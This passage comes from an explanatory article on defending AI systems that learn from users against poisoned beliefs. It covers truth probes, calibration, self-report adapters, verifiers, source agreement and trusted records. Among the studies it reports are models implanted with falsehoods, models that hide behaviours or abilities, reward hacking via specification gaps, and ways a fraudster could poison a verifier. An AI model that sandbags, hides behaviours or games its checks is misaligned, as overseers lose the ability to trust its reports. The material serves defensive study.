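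Slocum and colleagues found that such probes generally classified the implanted falsehoods, except the most blatant, as true and the facts they replaced as false. They then trained a stricter probe on a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true implanted facts, testing it each time on a subject it had not seen. It caught most of the falsehoods, but missed every one about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Even when the probe detected a falsehood, it may have responded to something other than disbelief, such as the expressions of surprise that were more common in the generated documents than in ordinary web pages.

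How the falsehood reaches the model matters too. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, taught a model with 27 billion weights false versions of 12 facts in two ways. One set of training answers came from a model instructed to assert the falsehood. The other came from a model given a coherent story about a world in which it was true. To measure how much of the original belief survived, the researchers calculated

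margin = [mean score of true statements − mean score of false ones] / spread of scores on unrelated text

If the means are 2.0 and 0.5 and the spread is 0.5, the margin is 3, so the probe still strongly favours the truth. After the bare assertions, models stated the falsehood, but many kept a positive margin. After the coherent story, most margins fell below zero. A probe could therefore detect when a model is repeating a claim it hasn't absorbed, but would probably miss a well-constructed lie.

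Unexpectedly, the larger the surviving belief's margin after training on bare assertions, the more often the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions (a correlation of 0.96). Training on the coherent story caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. An operator may therefore see fewer signs of trouble when the model believes a falsehood more fully. The same concern applies to true news that a model doesn't accept, because it can't tell a true update that contradicts its earlier knowledge from a lie.

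Probes also have trouble separating truth from things that usually accompany it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that early probes failed on simple negations. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on plain statements in a model's early layers classified negated statements almost exactly backwards, but the problem disappeared in the middle layers. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes worked across several kinds of truth but scored an AUC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well, so the information was present in the model, but the developer needed labelled examples of sycophancy to find it.

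Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows why the choice of examples matters so much. A model played a game in which it had to report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained a probe only on conversations with allies, where the true bit and the expected answer were always the same. The labels couldn't determine which of the two the probe had learned to read. With rivals they are opposites, so

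AUC for the truth = 1 − AUC for the expected answer

On a model that always lied to rivals, the probe's AUC for the truth was 0.006. It ranked the cases almost perfectly in reverse, which an investigator could mistake for proof that the model no longer represented the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, though it also had about twice as many examples. Because the prompt stated the secret bit, the result doesn't show that probes can recover facts a model has to remember.

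A truth probe therefore depends on someone else who knows the truth to choose its examples and label them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a developer can't assume a model has adopted an implanted belief, since checking this is as hard as determining what any model believes.

### Confidence and self-report

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Such a model could avoid learning from its own uncertain answers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, using 22,267 factual questions. The number of wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence rose by a factor of 10 to 35, and in one model it rose from 50 to 1,768.

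Asking again didn't expose most of these errors. When the researchers sampled ten more answers to each question, the model repeated the same false answer for 68.4% of the confident errors. Agreement between repeated answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.78 before this training and 0.51 afterwards. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) also found that confidently repeated errors were harder to detect than others.

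Huang and colleagues attribute confident errors partly to preference tuning, which keeps widening the gap between the preferred answer and its alternatives even when the model has no knowledge to support the preferred answer. Capping this gap reduced confident errors by up to 35.3% in one model. A system that learns from users' votes through preference tuning could become less well calibrated in the same way.

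Models also trust an answer more when it appears to be their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six models the same answers in either the assistant's message or the user's. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant's message, depending on how the researchers asked for the model's confidence. Moving the answer to the user's message improved calibration without retraining. An assistant reviewing its saved notes might benefit from the same change, since it wrote many of them itself.

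Another approach is to ask the model what training has changed. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) implanted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model, then trained one adapter that made each copy describe its implanted behaviour. They tested the adapter on 56 other models that had learned to hide a behaviour. An automated investigator, allowed ten guesses per model, found the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool.

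The reports also included false alarms. On two models that deliberately hid their abilities, 33.0% of the adapter's answers described such behavior, compared with 15.8% on models that did not hide theirs. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested the approach on eight retrained models and found report rates from zero to 100%.

Accurate self-reports sometimes emerge without such training. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models that had practised making decisions for fictional characters sometimes became able to describe the preferences they had learned. Models that described them accurately used more similar internal processes for deciding and reporting than models that did not. But in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), an artificially induced "pain" state changed models' behaviour, while their reports of it barely exceeded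 those in matched controls. A model's failure to report a change is therefore poor evidence that nothing has changed. And even if a model accurately reported that it now gives a helpline number ending in 02, the operator would still have to check whether the company had changed its number.

### A verifier that learns from the same data

A separate verifier can avoid the learner's mistakes, but only if it doesn't pick them up later. Suppose a verifier rejects 90% of false claims, and its errors on different wordings are independent. A fraudster who submits the wrong number in ten wordings has a chance of

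1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

of getting at least one accepted. If the verifier then trains on accepted claims, it may learn the wrong number itself. From then on, it could approve every repetition of the lie and reject the customers who try to correct it.

Freezing the verifier prevents this. The separate judge in Kongsilp's experiments classified 82.6% of a fixed set of user reactions correctly on the first day and 82.8% after two weeks, regardless of what had happened to the learner. But freezing also preserves errors. The larger model used to train Kongsilp's most careful judge misclassified about half of the sarcastic reactions in a test as approval. A frozen verifier also has no information about recent events, so it will eventually reject genuine news.

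To update the verifier safely, the operator needs a second verifier to check what the first one learns, and the second will need updating too. This regress ends only with something users' messages can't change, such as a record few people can edit or a test whose result doesn't depend on what users say. Adding models trained on the same conversations doesn't help much, because they are likely to make the same errors.

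### What agreement among sources can establish

If no single verifier is reliable enough, a system can compare many sources. Suppose three sources are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If three sources are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If two of the sources copy the third, the majority is right only 80% of the time, even though all three always agree.

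A system can do better than a simple majority by giving more weight to more reliable sources. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate each source's reliability without knowing any of the right answers. They wanted to combine doctors' conflicting judgements of the same patients. Their method starts with a provisional answer for each patient, such as the majority's. It then estimates how often each doctor errs, recalculates the answers with more weight on the reliable doctors, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

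Agreement between sources contains information about reliability. For yes-or-no questions, let source j be right with probability a_j, whichever answer is true. Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent and g₁₂ is the rate at which sources 1 and 2 agree, then

2g₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

Suppose sources 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Combining the three equations gives

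(2a₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

The square root is either 0.8 or −0.8, so source 1 is right either 90% or 10% of the time. The other two sources are right 80% and 70% of the time in the first case, and 20% and 30% in the second. Reversing every answer and every source's reliability fits the data exactly as well, and more data cannot change that. The system has to assume something, usually that most sources do better than chance. Knowing that one particular source does better than chance would also be enough.

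Copying between sources distorts the method's estimates further. Suppose three sources are each 80% reliable, and source 2 copies source 1. Sources 1 and 2 always agree with each other, and each agrees with source 3 on 68% of questions. The equations then give sources 1 and 2 a reliability of 100% and source 3 only 68%. A fraudster who gave the same answers from several accounts would gain credibility in the same way.

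Computer scientists call the wider problem truth discovery. Their methods give more weight to claims from trustworthy sources and more trust to sources whose claims look credible. In 2009 Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Équille and Divesh Srivastava added a way to detect copying, which uses the fact that shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers. Suppose two sources each err 20% of the time and there are ten equally likely wrong answers. They give the same wrong answer in 0.4% of cases if they are independent, and in 20% if one always copies the other. Copying makes a shared wrong answer 50 times as likely, but a shared right answer only 1.25 times as likely.

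This works poorly against someone who lies only once. Several accounts could give correct opening hours and delivery times for months, then all give the same false helpline number. They would share only one error, and the system would have to know already that the number was false. Provenance can help by revealing a common origin. Metales and Grabenheinrich mention a proposal to record the chain of people or agents that passed on each claim, modelled on the study of hadith, the reports of Muhammad's words and deeds.

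### Paying people to report honestly

A system could also reward users for honest reports. Since it doesn't know the right answers, it has to base the rewards on how the reports compare. In the simplest scheme, two people answer the same question and each receives one unit if they agree. If there are two equally common answers and each person is independently right 80% of the time, honest people agree 68% of the time. But if they arrange always to answer 01, they agree every time and receive more.

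In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a remedy that takes the rate at which two people agree on the same question and subtracts the rate at which they would agree if the system compared their answers to different questions. In this example, honest reporting earns 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18 per question, while always answering 01 earns 1 − 1 = 0.

The two people can still earn money by colluding, for example by agreeing to answer 01 to questions with an even number of words and 02 to the rest. Their answers always match on the same question but match only half the time on different ones, so they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If both reverse every honest answer, they earn as much as they would by being honest, which is the same symmetry as in Dawid and Skene's model. A modest payment also won't deter a fraudster who makes more money from a false helpline number.

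Such payments can make honest people less truthful. In a 2014 online experiment by Xi Alice Gao and colleagues, players paid for agreement learned to coordinate on uninformative answers, while most players who weren't paid this way reported truthfully. An operator can reduce the problem by mixing in questions whose answers it knows and paying for accuracy on those, but this again requires a trusted record.

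### Coherence and testimony

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether agreement among beliefs can justify them. Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by fitting into a large system of beliefs that explain and support each other. Their best argument is that nobody can check a belief against the world without relying on other beliefs. Even a thermometer reading is evidence only to someone with beliefs about thermometers. On this view, a system that compares a new claim with everything else it has learned is doing what any careful thinker does.

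The isolation objection to coherentism is that a set of beliefs can be consistent and still have no connection to the world. A good novel is coherent, and so were the 40,000 documents about baking cakes at 450 °F. In 1985 Laurence BonJour, who later abandoned coherentism, answered that believers must keep taking in observations they didn't choose and must generally trust them. A false set of beliefs would then be unlikely to stay coherent for long. This answer works better for an AI system with sensors or experiments than for an assistant that mostly observes messages from users, because a poisoner can write those messages.

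A more modest view is that coherence strengthens evidence but can't create it. In 1946 C. I. Lewis pointed out that if several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same unlikely story, it is probably true, because they are unlikely to have all invented the same one. Erik Olsson later argued in *Against Coherence* that this works only if the witnesses are independent and each report has some credibility of its own. Dawid and Skene's method needs similar assumptions.

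Philosophers also disagree about when to trust testimony, meaning what other people tell us. David Hume held that we should trust it only so far as experience has shown such reports to be reliable. Thomas Reid thought that people are naturally inclined to tell the truth and to believe each other, and that this trust needs no prior proof. C. A. J. Coady defended a view like Reid's by pointing out that people have checked only a tiny share of what they have been told, and that even their evidence for others' reliability comes largely from other people. Elizabeth Fricker argues that a listener must still watch for signs that a particular speaker is dishonest or ill-informed.

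The two sides are closer in practice than they sound, because those who trust by default still allow for reasons to doubt. One such reason is that a service lets anyone open an account and profit from a lie. But an assistant that required independent support for everything couldn't learn a customer's preferred delivery time, which only the customer knows. The assistant can reasonably take her word for that and ask for more evidence when she says the company's helpline has changed.

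### Claims that the world can test

A system can also check some answers without relying on anyone's word. It can run a program and see whether it returns the right total. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated axioms by fixed rules, so users' votes for a bad proof make no difference. A system can also compare predictions with what happens. In Kongsilp's simulated shop, the one model that learned from true outcomes for a whole year stayed between 55 and 64 points after its first two weeks, while those that judged themselves collapsed.

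Scoring predictions can also reward honest uncertainty. The Brier score of a forecast is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The expected Brier score is lowest, and therefore best, when the forecast matches the true probability. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, while a forecast of 100% scores 0.30. However, it takes about 150 yes-or-no predictions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a forecaster who is right 60% of the time from one who guesses, with a 5% risk of mistaking a guesser for a good forecaster.

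Every test also leaves something open.

| Claim | Possible test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| This program sorts a list | Run it on examples | Inputs that nobody tried, and security flaws |
| This theorem is true | Check a formal proof | Whether the formal statement says what the user meant |
| The parcel will arrive on Friday | Wait until Friday | What to tell the customer before then |
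| The helpline number ends in 02 | Call it | Whether the person who answers works for the company |
| This reply is too flattering | None that everyone accepts | Whose standard to use |

A formal statement can differ from what a user meant in ways that are easy to overlook. If a developer specifies only that a sorting program's output must be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification, and a proof checker will correctly confirm that it does. A system can also find such gaps through training, as Cursor's Composer did with its broken tool calls.

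A coding assistant can test a larger share of its work than a support assistant can. Many support questions are about what a company has decided or what a customer wants, and the assistant often can't observe the outcome. Tests are least useful for one-off personal advice, where nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. More capable systems could test more claims, for instance by running experiments or checking a database, but they can't test a standard that people haven't agreed on.

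### Who chooses the trusted record

Where no test is available, someone has to decide which record the system should trust. The choice is easiest when the record's owner also decides the fact. For example, the retailer assigns its own helpline number, so its directory is the natural record to trust, though the directory can still contain a typing error or be out of date.

Most records only describe facts that their owners don't control. A medical guideline can be wrong about whether two drugs are safe together, and guidelines in different countries may disagree. The owner of a record may also benefit from a particular answer. A retailer is the right source for its telephone number, but not necessarily for customers' legal right to a refund, which its assistant should take from the law. An operator therefore has to choose records by subject, which gives it considerable power over what the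 assistant accepts as true.

For disputed questions, the operator can have the assistant name the record it relied on and keep conflicting claims side by side with their sources. Users can then see and challenge the assistant's choice, though they still may not know which source is right. If users' objections could replace the record automatically, objecting would become another way for users, including fraudsters, to teach the system. Someone outside the learning loop has to review the objections and be able to correct the record when an objection is justified.
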